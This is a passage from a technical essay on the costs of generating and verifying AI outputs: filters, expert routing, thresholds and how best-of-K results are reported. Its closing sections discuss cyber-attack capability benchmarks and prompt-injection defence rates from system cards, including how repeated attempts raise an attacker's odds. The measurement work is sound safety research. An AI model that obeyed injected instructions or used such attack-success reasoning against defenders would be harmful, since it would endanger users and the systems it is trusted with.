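The cost formula holds if the system stops as soon as the verifier accepts a candidate. Always generating and checking 20 candidates costs $22 per task for an accuracy of 0.630, or $35 per correct answer. Stopping at the first acceptance, with the same limit of 20, gives the same accuracy at $12.22 per correct answer.

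Stopping at the first accepted candidate saves less when many tasks never produce one, because the system then uses its whole budget on them. In simulations based on CodeContests data, Iyengar found that stopping early saved 5–25% of the budget at about the same accuracy. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised accuracy by 0.56 percentage points on average.

If generating a sample costs g and checking it costs v, checking makes up v/(g + v) of the total cost, whatever the solve rate or the verifier's accuracy. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models write false news articles and an AI agent fact-check them using web search. Checking cost 3 to 169 times as much as writing, which would make it 75% to over 99% of the total.

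Expensive checks also change which model is cheaper. Suppose a weak model costs $0.01 per candidate and has a solve rate of 0.05, while a strong one costs $0.50 and has a solve rate of 0.2. With a free, perfect verifier, a correct answer costs $0.20 on average from the weak model and $2.50 from the strong one. If each check costs $5, those averages rise to $100.20 and $27.50. The strong model is cheaper whenever a check costs more than about $0.15, because it needs only a quarter as many checks.

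### When submitting an answer pays

Now suppose that a correct answer brings a benefit B and a wrong one causes a loss L. Submitting an accepted answer pays if precision × B is greater than (1 − precision) × L, or

precision > L / (B + L).

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good (L = 4B), accepted answers do more good than harm on average only if precision exceeds 0.8. With p = 0.1 and τ = 0.9, precision is 0.667 when f = 0.05, which is too low, but rises to 0.833 when f = 0.02.

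The highest tolerable false acceptance rate is τpB / ((1 − p)L), which is 0.025 here. At p = 0.01 it is 0.0023, so a verifier that is good enough for one set of tasks may not be good enough for a harder one. *NOVA* describes a similar *contamination trap* in AI-driven discovery. As a search uses up the easy discoveries, new correct results become rarer, and a verifier with a fixed false acceptance rate can accept wrong results faster than correct ones.

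Passing the precision test doesn't guarantee a profit, because the benefit must also cover the cost of all the rejected candidates. The whole process pays only if

B > (g + v)/(τp) + L · f(1 − p)/(τp).

With f = 0.02, L = 4B and the prices above, the right side is $12.22 + 0.8B, so a correct answer must be worth more than $61. With no false acceptances, it would only have to be worth more than $12.22.

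### Why the best number of attempts can be small

Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval to measure the effect of penalizing wrong programs. For each task, they submitted the first program that passed the original tests within K attempts. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points depending on the penalty being tested, and a task with no passing program scored zero. They repeated this with 1,000 random orderings of the programs and did not deduct points for computation.

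The best K was often below 10. With a penalty of 4, it was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to attempt the tasks at all.

If every task had the same solve rate, every accepted answer would have the same precision, so with free computation the best K would be either zero or unlimited. A limit in between makes sense only because later acceptances are less reliable than earlier ones.

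For example, in the earlier two-group summary of Llama 3.1 8B, the solve rate is 0.87 on 58% of tasks and 0.13 on the rest. With τ = 1 and f = 0.25, 10% of the easy tasks and 65% of the hard ones need a second attempt. The values below are calculated from these figures.

| Attempt | Tasks that reach it | Share of these that are hard | Precision of programs accepted on this attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
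| 1 | 100% | 42% | 84% |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 58% |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | 12% | above 99% | 38% |

The system should stop before the attempt at which precision falls below L/(B + L). If L = B, the threshold is 50% and two attempts are best. If L = 4B, the threshold is 80% and only the first attempt clears it. Allowing one attempt gains an average of 0.118B per task, while allowing two loses an average of 0.043B. If L = 8B, even the first attempt produces an average loss.

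The best K was much higher for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, especially when the penalty was small, because the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose slowly with K. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference between models. They also had no data on how large the penalty is in real software projects, where the error in a wrong program can be anything from a harmless bug to a security hole.

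The penalty also changes the advice about spending savings on unsolved tasks. Spending them this way raises accuracy, but the unsolved tasks are mostly hard, so the additional answers are the least reliable. It is worthwhile only if wrong answers do little harm or the verifier rarely accepts them.

### More solutions or more verdicts?

When a language model does the checking, generation and verification compete for the same computing budget. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, studied this choice using verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The same model, sometimes with extra training for checking, wrote S solutions and judged each one V times. The system submitted the solution with the highest average score. If a verdict takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, the cost is proportional to

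S(1 + λV).

For the trained verifiers, λ was 2, so a budget of 65 units could cover 65 solutions with no verdicts, 13 with 2 verdicts each, 5 with 6 each, or 1 with 32.

Verification looks efficient when a comparison leaves out the computation used for verdicts. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B with 32 verdicts per solution needed a quarter as many solutions as majority voting to match its accuracy. When Singhi and colleagues counted the verdicts, verification needed eight times as much computation as voting. The next table shows this and three similar comparisons, with computation as a multiple of voting's.

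| Model | Benchmark | Computation to match voting | Computation for a larger gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained verifier | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The MATH tests used only 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8% amounts to at most about five problems. Verification did better on harder problems: on AIME 2024, the trained Llama verifier nearly doubled voting's accuracy, though it used 256 times the computation. Voting accuracy on MATH stopped rising at about 128 solutions, so a team with a large compute budget loses little by using the rest of it on verdicts.

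Better verifiers reduce the computation needed to reach a given accuracy. The trained verifier needed up to 16 times less than an untrained one. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, so the reduction may be different for current ones.

To find the best split, Singhi and colleagues tried up to 128 solutions with up to 128 verdicts each and recorded which combination was most accurate at each budget C. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best choices followed

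S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39.

With ten times the budget, a team following this rule would generate 3.7 times as many solutions and request 2.5 times as many verdicts for each. The rule only works if the team starts from a good split, because the exponents only determine how to scale it up. The exponents also depend on how much repeated verdicts help, which varied between tasks in the experiments with several judges.

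### Planning from a labelled pilot

Iyengar's alternative is to measure the models and the verifier on a small set of labelled tasks, then calculate the best split for the budget. The planner works in three steps:

1. Generate a pilot sample, usually 32 candidates per task, and record which candidates are correct and which the verifier accepts.
2. Estimate how solve rates vary between tasks, how often different models fail on the same ones, and how the verifier's errors are correlated.
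3. Use the success formula to predict the accuracy of every combination of models, sample counts and checks that fits the budget, and choose the best.

Iyengar ran the pilot on half of the tasks and tested the plan on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each rule lost compared with the best split in hindsight, averaged over budgets. A dash means Iyengar did not report the rule for that test.

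| Rule | MATH, simulated verifier | CodeContests, public tests | MATH-500, model judges | GPQA, model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Planner that assumes independent errors | 1.69 | 1.46 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Singhi and colleagues' exponents | 11.95 | – | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always use the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Divide the budget equally among models | 16.73 | 2.33 | – | – |
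| One judge call per candidate | – | – | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per candidate | – | – | 1.69 | 3.84 |

The losses of about 12 points on MATH come from small budgets. One answer from Llama-3-70B uses about eight times as much of the budget as one from Llama-3-8B, so a rule that always uses the larger model sometimes can't produce even one answer. With a budget equal to four answers from the smaller model, the planner drew three candidates from that model and reached 36% accuracy. This result is not evidence against the exponents, because Singhi and colleagues studied how to divide a budget for one model, and Iyengar added the choice of model.

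When large and small models have the same price per token, always using the strongest model is the best rule on CodeContests, scoring about half a point higher than the planner.

Choosing a good split requires less accuracy than forecasting results. On MATH, the planner's worst prediction at each budget was off by 11.1 points on average, but its choices lost only 0.54 points. Most of the error affected all the options equally, so it did not change their ranking.

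The per-task budgets in this comparison do not include the cost of a pilot. On MATH, the pilot required 32 labelled answers per problem on 64 problems for each model. Labelling is cheap with an answer key, but if an expert had to label each answer for $50, the 2,048 labels for one model would cost about $100,000. A pilot makes sense for a team that will run the same system on many similar tasks.

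### When not to filter

The amount of checking should depend on the number of attempts, as the software repair data show. With a single attempt, the filter described earlier cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system had no other patch to submit when the filter rejected a correct one. Iyengar's planner used no filter with one attempt, a lenient one with two, and a stricter one with four or more. Across different numbers of attempts, the planner lost 0.33 points compared with the best choice in hindsight, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 lost 2.62.

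This advice assumes that wrong patches do no harm. With one attempt at each of 100 issues, the filter rejects 7.4 correct patches. If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, the filter is worthwhile when it also rejects more than 7.4 of the 67.5 wrong patches. If a wrong patch does four times as much harm, the filter needs to reject only about two.

### Mixing models

A second model is useful if it can solve the tasks on which the first keeps failing. Suppose model A has a solve rate of 0.2 on half of the tasks and zero on the other half. Ten candidates per task from A give a coverage of 0.446. If five of the ten come instead from a model B that solves only the other half, also at a rate of 0.2, coverage rises to 0.672. If B solves only the same tasks as A, at the same rate, coverage stays at 0.446.

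Real models resemble the second case more than the first. On MATH, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80, and on 38 of the 128 problems, both models succeed less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two would add 5 percentage points if their failures were independent, but it actually added 1.6. Iyengar's planner, which estimates the correlation from the pilot, predicted 2.4.

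Adding many more systems does not remove all the shared failures. All 175 systems whose results Iyengar collected failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and 67 of the 500 were each solved by fewer than 5% of the systems.

### What verification costs in practice

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports prices for checking long office and programming tasks, where the output may be a report, a spreadsheet or a software patch. A model makes ten attempts at each task and then acts as the verifier, which can open the source files, repeat calculations and run code. One part of the system investigates claims on which the attempts disagree, and another looks for errors they all share. A final step picks the best attempt and can correct it.

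| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of a single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Score after selection | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Score after selection and correction | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Score with perfect selection | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Cost of selection per task | $1.44 | $3.92 |
| Cost of selection without the cache discount | $5.40 | $13.06 |

The scores are averages over five benchmarks, some of which give partial credit. Selection recovered 28% of the gap to perfect selection for Gemini and 30% for Claude. Applying the corrections cost about three times as much as selection.

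AI companies charge less for text that their systems have recently processed. This discount matters because the verifier rereads the same files many times, and between 86% and 91% of its input qualified. With Gemini, selection cost a tenth as much as the pairwise judge of Kwok and colleagues and produced about twice the gain.

Generating the attempts cost far more than choosing among them, whereas in the fact-checking example generation cost less than checking. The full set of about 26,000 attempts cost over $100,000, or roughly $40 for each group of ten. Selection added less than 10% to that, averaged over the two models. The verifier was cheap to run, but it left about 70% of the gap unrecovered.

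### Does human checking become the bottleneck?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that doing a task with AI will keep getting cheaper, but checking the result will stay expensive because human time and experience are limited. They call the growing difference between what AI can do and what people can afford to check the *measurability gap*. They think chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first because users can check the output in seconds.

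Their model is theoretical, but the cost formula leads to a similar conclusion. As g approaches zero, the cost of a correct answer approaches v/(τp). Cheaper generation then makes almost no difference, and only a cheaper check, a higher solve rate or fewer false rejections can lower the cost.

Catalini and colleagues also predict that companies will find it profitable to skip checking when others bear the harm from wrong answers. For example, with the same prices and verifier as before but a model with a solve rate of 0.9, each correct answer costs $0.11 without checking and comes with an average of 0.11 wrong answers. Checking raises the cost to $1.36 and reduces the wrong answers to 0.006. Each wrong answer avoided therefore costs about $12, which a company has no reason to pay if it does not bear the harm.

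A better model further weakens the incentive to check. If the solve rate rises to 0.99, there are fewer errors to catch, so avoiding each one costs about $119. Checking is worthwhile only where an error would cost more than that.

Using AI as the checker would avoid the limit on human time. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence when the checker shares blind spots with the system it checks, and the correlated errors of model judges support this concern. Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of human experts, because people learn to check work by doing the routine tasks that AI is taking over.

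Some valuable work takes very little effort to check, though. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, was about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one set of complex numbers into another. It stated that such a map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is a nonzero constant. In July 2026, mathematicians announced a counterexample in three dimensions that the AI model Claude Fable had helped to find.

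Checking the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture takes two short calculations. The first shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere, and the second shows that the map sends three different points to the same point, so it has no inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new.

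Finding the map was much harder. The determinant could have a degree as high as 18, so 1,329 coefficients must vanish for it to be constant. The map has degree seven, and a general polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore considered a discovery by brute force highly unlikely.

Computers could also do the checking. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verified the map in the proof checker Isabelle. The entry is dated July 20, the day of the announcement. Others published checks in Lean the same day.

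The effort needed to check an answer depends on its form as well as on the difficulty of the problem. A counterexample can be a few lines long, whereas a proof of the conjecture might have taken experts months to read. This fits the model of Catalini and colleagues, which includes a category for work that is cheap both to automate and to check. Human checking therefore need not limit progress in every field.

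Even here, understanding the answer took more human effort than confirming it. Tao's post rebuilds the counterexample from simpler ideas to explain why it works, but Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step.

Other kinds of work could become easier to check if authors presented them differently. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, points out that every reader of a scientific paper has to reconstruct its argument from the prose. Ma proposes that authors also publish a *blueprint*, a map of the paper's claims, evidence and assumptions that readers can check piece by piece. A blueprint that took $500 of an author's time and saved each reader $50 would pay for itself after ten readers, but the author would get none of the savings.

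## Which candidates should get the expensive check?

Suppose generating a candidate costs 1, an expert's check costs 10 and is never wrong, and the solve rate is 0.1. If the expert checks every candidate, a correct answer costs 110 on average. A free filter with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1 cuts this to about 31, but it discards a tenth of the correct candidates before the expert sees them.

### Filtering before the expert

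The filter passes 18% of all candidates, half of them correct. For a system in which the expert checks only what passes, Dughmi and colleagues give

cost per correct answer = (generation cost + check cost × share passed) / (share that is correct and passes).

Here the formula gives (1 + 10 × 0.18) / 0.09 = 31.1. Precision stays at 100% because the system submits only answers the expert has approved. The table applies the formula to other filters.

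| Filter | τ | f | Candidates per correct answer | Expert checks per correct answer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 110 |
| The filter above | 0.9 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 2 | 31.1 |
| Stricter | 0.5 | 0.02 | 20 | 1.4 | 33.6 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 120 |
| Backwards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 100 | 82 | 920 |

The stricter filter discards half of the correct candidates but uses only slightly more resources per correct answer, because replacements take little to generate. If a check used 100 units, the stricter filter would be the better choice, using 156 units per correct answer compared with 211 for the looser filter.

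Dughmi and colleagues prove that if the filter gives a score and the system may submit only checked answers, the optimal rule is to send a candidate to the expert when its score is above a single threshold. Let J be the expected cost of finding a correct answer from scratch. A check that succeeds saves J, so a candidate is worth checking when its chance of being correct exceeds (check cost)/J. In the example this is 10/31.1, or 0.32, so candidates that pass the filter are worth checking, with a 0.5 chance of being correct, and those that fail are not, with a chance of about 0.01.

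For a new task, J and what a given score implies are both unknown, so Dughmi and colleagues' algorithm works in rounds with growing budgets. Each round generates more candidates, ranks all the unchecked ones by score and checks the top few, stopping at the first correct answer. With checks ten times as expensive as candidates, the algorithm found a correct answer in every trial. The cheapest fixed plan that also always succeeded cost 2.9 times as much in mathematics and 5.5 times as much in programming. Both figures exclude problems with no correct answer among the 512 samples.

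If the expert has time for only B checks, a larger pool of K candidates helps only as far as the scores can pick out the best of it. With the yes-or-no filter, half of what the expert reads is correct, however long the queue. You proves that the expected number of correct candidates among the B is at most

Bp + 0.59√(JKB),

where J now stands for the information, in bits, that a score carries about correctness. Quadrupling the pool can at most double the second term. The real gain may be much smaller. If scores have a thin upper tail, as in a normal distribution, it grows only with the logarithm of K.

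### Three options and two thresholds

Sometimes a system is also allowed to submit an answer without an expert check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy is then to reject answers with low scores, accept those with high scores and send the rest to the expert. The proof compares three losses. Let w be the probability that an answer is correct, v the loss from using an expert check, L the loss from accepting a wrong answer and M the loss from rejecting a correct one.

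- Asking the expert costs v.
- Accepting without a check costs (1 − w)L on average.
- Rejecting without a check costs wM on average.

Asking the expert is the cheapest option when w lies between v/M and 1 − v/L. With v = 10, L = 100 and M = 50, the system should reject candidates with w below 0.2 and accept those with w above 0.9. If L and M are equal and less than twice the price of a check, it should never ask the expert.

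Dughmi and colleagues' rule is a special case. Forbidding unchecked answers makes L infinite, which removes the upper threshold. The loss from rejecting a correct candidate, M, equals the cost of finding another, J, so the lower threshold is again 0.32.

The proof assumes that the cheap scores are *calibrated*. For example, 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. The scores must also be *sharp*, meaning that they are often close to 0 or 1. A verifier that gives every answer the average solve rate is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The next table uses the same prices and assumes that half of the answers are correct. In the last two rows, each score goes to half of the answers.

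| Scores | Share actually correct | What the policy does | Average cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every answer | 50% | The expert checks everything | 10 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 5% or 95% | Never asks the expert | 3.75 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 30% or 70% | Never asks the expert | 22.5 |

The verifier in the last row is sharp but overconfident, and acting on its scores costs more than twice as much as checking every answer. Correcting the scores to 0.3 and 0.7 would make the policy send every answer to the expert, and the cost would fall to 10.

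### Learning the thresholds from the expert's verdicts

Calibration is hard to guarantee on new questions, so Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that doesn't need it. The user sets two targets: α, the share of wrong answers that the system may accept unchecked, and β, the share of correct answers that it may reject unchecked. The algorithm then handles answers one at a time:

1. Compare the answer's cheap score with the current reject and accept thresholds.
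2. Ask the expert if the score falls between them. Otherwise accept or reject the answer directly, but with a small probability q ask the expert anyway.
3. If the expert finds the answer wrong, move the accept threshold. Raise it by η(1 − α)/q if the score was above it, and lower it by ηα/q if not.
4. If the expert finds the answer correct, move the reject threshold. Lower it by η(1 − β)/q if the score was below it, and raise it by ηβ/q if not.

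The step size η controls how fast the thresholds move, and q is 1 when the score falls between them. The upward and downward moves of the accept threshold cancel out when a share α of wrong answers score above it. Dividing by q corrects for the confident cases the expert doesn't see. If the expert sees one in ten confident cases, each one seen counts ten times.

Without the random checks in step 2, the system would never detect that it had accepted a wrong answer. Even if the accept threshold were so low that nearly every answer passed, the system would get no verdicts showing that the threshold should be raised.

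Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the share of wrong answers accepted unchecked exceeds α by at most

(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(qN)) + ln(4/δ)/(3qN),

where N is the number of wrong answers so far and q is the lowest rate of random checks. The same bound holds for β and correct answers. It requires no assumptions about the questions, the model or the cheap verifier, but it is loose. With η = 0.05, q = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the margin is 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and 3 points after 100,000.

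In the experiments, the error rates came much closer to their targets than that. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered MATH problems, a DeepSeek model scored the answers, and GPT-4o stood in for the expert by comparing the answers with the answer key. With both targets at 5%, the final error rates at three difficulty levels were between 4.3% and 5.3%. Kiyani and colleagues used different step sizes and starting thresholds in different settings, so a new user may need to tune them to get the same result.

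Another test of the algorithm used small Sudoku puzzles, where the imperfect verifier scored each move and a program with access to the solution acted as the expert.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Expert calls per puzzle | Share of full checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert checks every move | 44.2% | 5.32 | 100% |
| Targets of 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 | 54% |
| Targets of 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 | 39% |
| Targets of 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 | 23% |
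| Targets of 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 | 13% |
| Cheap verifier only | 33.6% | 0 | 0% |

With targets of 5%, the system kept 80% of the benefit of full checking with 39% of the calls. Savings were smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where it reached 60% accuracy with 2 calls per problem, compared with 63.5% at 2.8 calls. The low-compute scores identified correct answers less clearly on those problems, giving them 0.64 on average, compared with 0.90 on the easy problems.

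The whole system, including the expert, behaves like one verifier with f = α and τ = 1 − β. With both targets at 5%, 68% of the submitted answers are correct at a solve rate of 0.1 and 16% at 0.01, so a 5% target does not mean that 95% of them are correct. A team working on hard tasks would need a far smaller α, which would require many more expert calls.

### Checking claims that candidates share

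A check can cover just part of a candidate. Suppose eight answers about a medical scan differ on whether it is an MRI or a CT, whether it shows the left or right side, and whether the finding is a tumour or fluid. If each combination occurs once, settling these three points leaves exactly one answer.

*Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang et al.) analyzes an ideal case in which each check of a yes-or-no claim halves the number of remaining candidates, so M checks can separate 2^M of them. Rejecting a whole candidate removes only that one. With 64 candidates, six claim checks always identify the correct answer, while whole-candidate checks may take 63. This requires perfect checks. If each of the six is right 90% of the time, all six are right only 53% of the time.

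Real candidates seldom cover every combination of claims, and checking a claim that the leading candidates agree on can't help choose between them. The method starts from the vote counts and estimates how much each check would raise the expected score of the best candidate. It then runs the check with the highest estimated gain per unit of resources used. Confirming a claim raises the scores of the candidates that assert it and lowers the scores of those that deny it. The method repeats these steps until the budget runs out or no remaining check seems worth the resources.

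Zhang and colleagues tested this on four sets of questions about medical images. A Qwen model gave 16 answers to each question, and a larger Qwen model did the checking.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Coverage | Answers fixed | Answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med | 63.3% | 82.1% | 38 | 32 | +0.26 points |
| PathVQA | 29.3% | 61.5% | 208 | 165 | +0.43 points |
| PMC-VQA | 36.4% | 65.1% | 240 | 182 | +0.58 points |
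| MedXpertQA-MM | 33.4% | 64.7% | 20 | 12 | +0.40 points |

These gains close only 1–2% of the gap between voting and coverage, and the 95% intervals for VQA-Med and MedXpertQA-MM include zero. VQA-Med was the only dataset where carefully choosing which claims to check was clearly better than choosing them at random.

The main reason seems to be that the claim checks carried little information. When the larger model judged a claim from the whole image, answers that its judgment supported were correct only 0.4 to 7.8 percentage points more often than answers that its judgment contradicted. When it judged whole answers, the difference was 22 to 43 points. Whole-answer checks were therefore much more informative in these experiments, the reverse of the ideal case. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of each kind of check from the same questions they used to measure accuracy,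 which tends to make the method look better than it is.

### Sending the expert only what survives

For a hard mathematical problem, publishing an unchecked proof may be unacceptable, and throwing away a rare correct one may be almost as bad. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies a filter for this case. The AI can only reject solutions, and an expert reviews all the rest and makes the final decision. The filter is meant to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting at most a set share of correct ones, such as 5%. For each correct solution found, the expert reviews that solution and an average of f(1 − p)/(τp) wrong ones that also passed the filter.

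The OSVerify system separates finding errors from confirming them. It divides a written solution into halves and then quarters, and a model looks for errors in the whole solution and in each part. A second model judges each suspected error 16 times, classifying it each time as imaginary, minor or serious. OSVerify rejects the solution if enough of the 16 verdicts on any one error are "serious".

Nie and colleagues argue that confirming a specific error is easier than judging a whole proof. On research-level problems, the same model had an AUC of 0.90 when judging suspected errors and 0.68 when judging whole solutions. The comparison is imperfect because another AI model supplied the ground-truth labels for the suspected errors, while people labelled the solutions.

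The next table uses results from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on those research problems. The last two columns give the expert's calculated workload, assuming that each filter loses 5% of correct solutions.

| Filter | Wrong solutions rejected | Reviews per correct solution, p = 0.1 | Reviews per correct solution, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 | 100 |
| 16 votes on the whole solution | 35.9% | 7.1 | 68 |
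| OSVerify | 58.0% | 5.0 | 45 |
| OSVerify with a trained second model | 62.3% | 4.6 | 40 |

On problems from the Putnam competition, the three filters rejected 38.4%, 70.4% and 89.6% of wrong solutions. OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per solution on another benchmark, half of them to confirm errors. But when each filter used about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution, OSVerify rejected 86% of wrong solutions and voting rejected 41%, so more computation doesn't explain OSVerify's lead.

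These figures count reviews rather than hours. A wrong proof that survives the filter probably takes an expert longer to refute than an obviously wrong one, so the saving in time may be smaller. In research use, OSVerify helped an AI system prove three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, a set of ideas connecting number theory with other fields. OSVerify accepted the final proofs, and experts then confirmed them.

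The main results do not guarantee the 5% limit, because Nie and colleagues chose each rejection threshold on the same solutions they used for testing. To get a guarantee, they ran a separate experiment in which they set the threshold at the second-highest rejection score among 100 correct solutions to other Putnam problems. If new correct solutions come from the same distribution, the chance that this threshold rejects more than 5% of them is below 10%. In the test, it rejected 2 of 50 correct solutions and 45 of 58 wrong ones. Under the same procedure, voting could not reject anything.

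Such a guarantee requires at least 45 known correct solutions for a limit of 5%, and 230 for a limit of 1%. Open problems may have none, and solutions to competition problems may be a poor substitute.

### When the cheap verifier is confidently wrong

Routing saves money by skipping the expensive check on some candidates, so it does the most damage when the cheap verifier gives a wrong verdict with high confidence. In the opening example, the filter rejects a tenth of the correct candidates. If it rejects them at random, accuracy with 20 candidates falls only from 0.878 to 0.848, and sampling more candidates makes up the difference. If it instead rejects every correct candidate on a tenth of the tasks, accuracy falls to 0.790 and can never exceed 0.9. This could happen if the filter always rejects an unusual but valid method of proof.

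Wrong answers that the verifier confidently accepts are just as hard to notice. Kiyani and colleagues' guarantee holds on average over all answers, and their policy uses only the score, so the system can meet a 5% target while accepting every wrong answer to one rare type of question. If it has accepted 40 such answers and sends 5% of its confident cases to the expert, the expert has a 13% chance of seeing none of them. The danger is greater with a strong generator, because model judges accept its mistakes more often.

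A ranking can also put wrong candidates above correct ones. The backwards filter in the first table makes a correct answer cost eight times as much as it would with no filter. Dughmi and colleagues prove that some assumption about how scores relate to correctness is unavoidable. Without one, every policy has a case in which it costs at least r/4 times as much as a policy that knows the relationship, where r is the price of a check divided by the price of a candidate.

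Sending only disagreements to the expert also misses errors that two procedures share. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) compared two procedures for answering questions about 48 forecasts of electricity demand in Singapore. The procedures disagreed on five, and rechecking those five was enough to prove that the two were equally accurate. Rechecking all 48 showed that each was right on only eight.

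An expert can look for such errors by checking a random sample of rejected candidates, but few of these are correct (only 1.2% in the opening example). Fifty extra checks would cost 500, as much as finding 16 correct answers, and would still have a 54% chance of finding no errors.

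## How should a best-of-K result be measured and reported?

The earlier results for GPT-5.4 nano, which made eight attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, include three percentages that answer different questions.

| Number | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy (68.4%) | How often is the model right if it tries once? |
| Accuracy with a named selector (76.4%) | How often does the whole system submit a correct answer? |
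| Coverage (79.0%) | How often could someone who recognizes a correct answer find one among the K candidates? |

Someone choosing a product needs to know its accuracy with the selector, because users receive the answer the selector picks. Comparing one model's coverage with another's single-sample accuracy favors the first model, because coverage is the accuracy it would have with a perfect verifier, and the second model is measured without any verifier.

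The number of attempts allowed also changes how far apart two models look. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article about the OpenAI model, reports results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. Sol therefore failed nearly four times as many tasks as Astra with one attempt, and about 39 times as many with four.

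### Coverage in tests for dangerous abilities

Someone trying to break into a computer usually learns at once whether an attempt worked. This makes the target a nearly perfect verifier, so coverage is a better guide than single-sample accuracy to what an attacker could achieve.

OpenAI used coverage for two of three cybersecurity benchmarks in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a report on the model's safety tests. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model must exploit vulnerable software to find hidden text. OpenAI ran the model 16 times on each challenge and reported pass@12. In the cyber range, which simulates attacks on a whole network, the model passed a scenario if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

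A pass in the cyber range shows that the model can complete an attack, but not that it does so reliably. A model that succeeds in about 4% of attempts has an even chance of passing a scenario, because one success in 16 attempts is enough. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 11 of the 15 scenarios and the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, but chance alone could explain a difference of one. GPT-5.2-Codex, which is older than both, passed a scenario that they failed. Reporting the number of successes out of 16 would be more informative than reporting a pass or a fail.

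In the third benchmark, CVE-Bench, the model must attack web applications with known kinds of weakness. OpenAI reported single-sample accuracy over three attempts at each challenge because it wanted to measure consistency, since repeated attempts cost money and can alert the defenders. Coverage does not penalize failed attempts, although they often harm the attacker outside a test.

An outside test in the same card shows how far the two numbers can differ. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in 11% of its attempts at long attack scenarios but solved 5 of the 11 scenarios. The card's summary omits the number of attempts per scenario, which readers need to interpret the second figure.

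The same logic applies to defences. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts the model as withstanding an attacker with n attempts only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n. The card also reports a per-attempt defence success rate for prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions for the model. That rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts on the same target are independent, 100 attempts would succeed at least once against up to 98% of targets at the old rate and up to 19% at the new one. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

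### Estimating coverage

Suppose a model produces n candidates for a task and c of them are correct. The standard estimate of coverage for any K up to n is the share of all possible sets of K candidates that contain a correct one:

coverage estimate = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With n = 20, c = 2 and K = 5, the chance that a set misses both correct candidates is (15 × 14)/(20 × 19) = 0.553, so the estimate is 0.447.

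Putting the observed solve rate into 1 − (1 − p)^K underestimates coverage on average. If the true solve rate is 0.1, coverage at K = 5 is 0.410. Over many repetitions with 20 candidates each, the standard estimate averages 0.410, while the estimate from this formula averages 0.378.

OpenAI describes its capture-the-flag score as pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", which leaves the calculation unclear. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, the standard estimate of pass@12 is 0.75, but counting only the best set of 12 would give 1.

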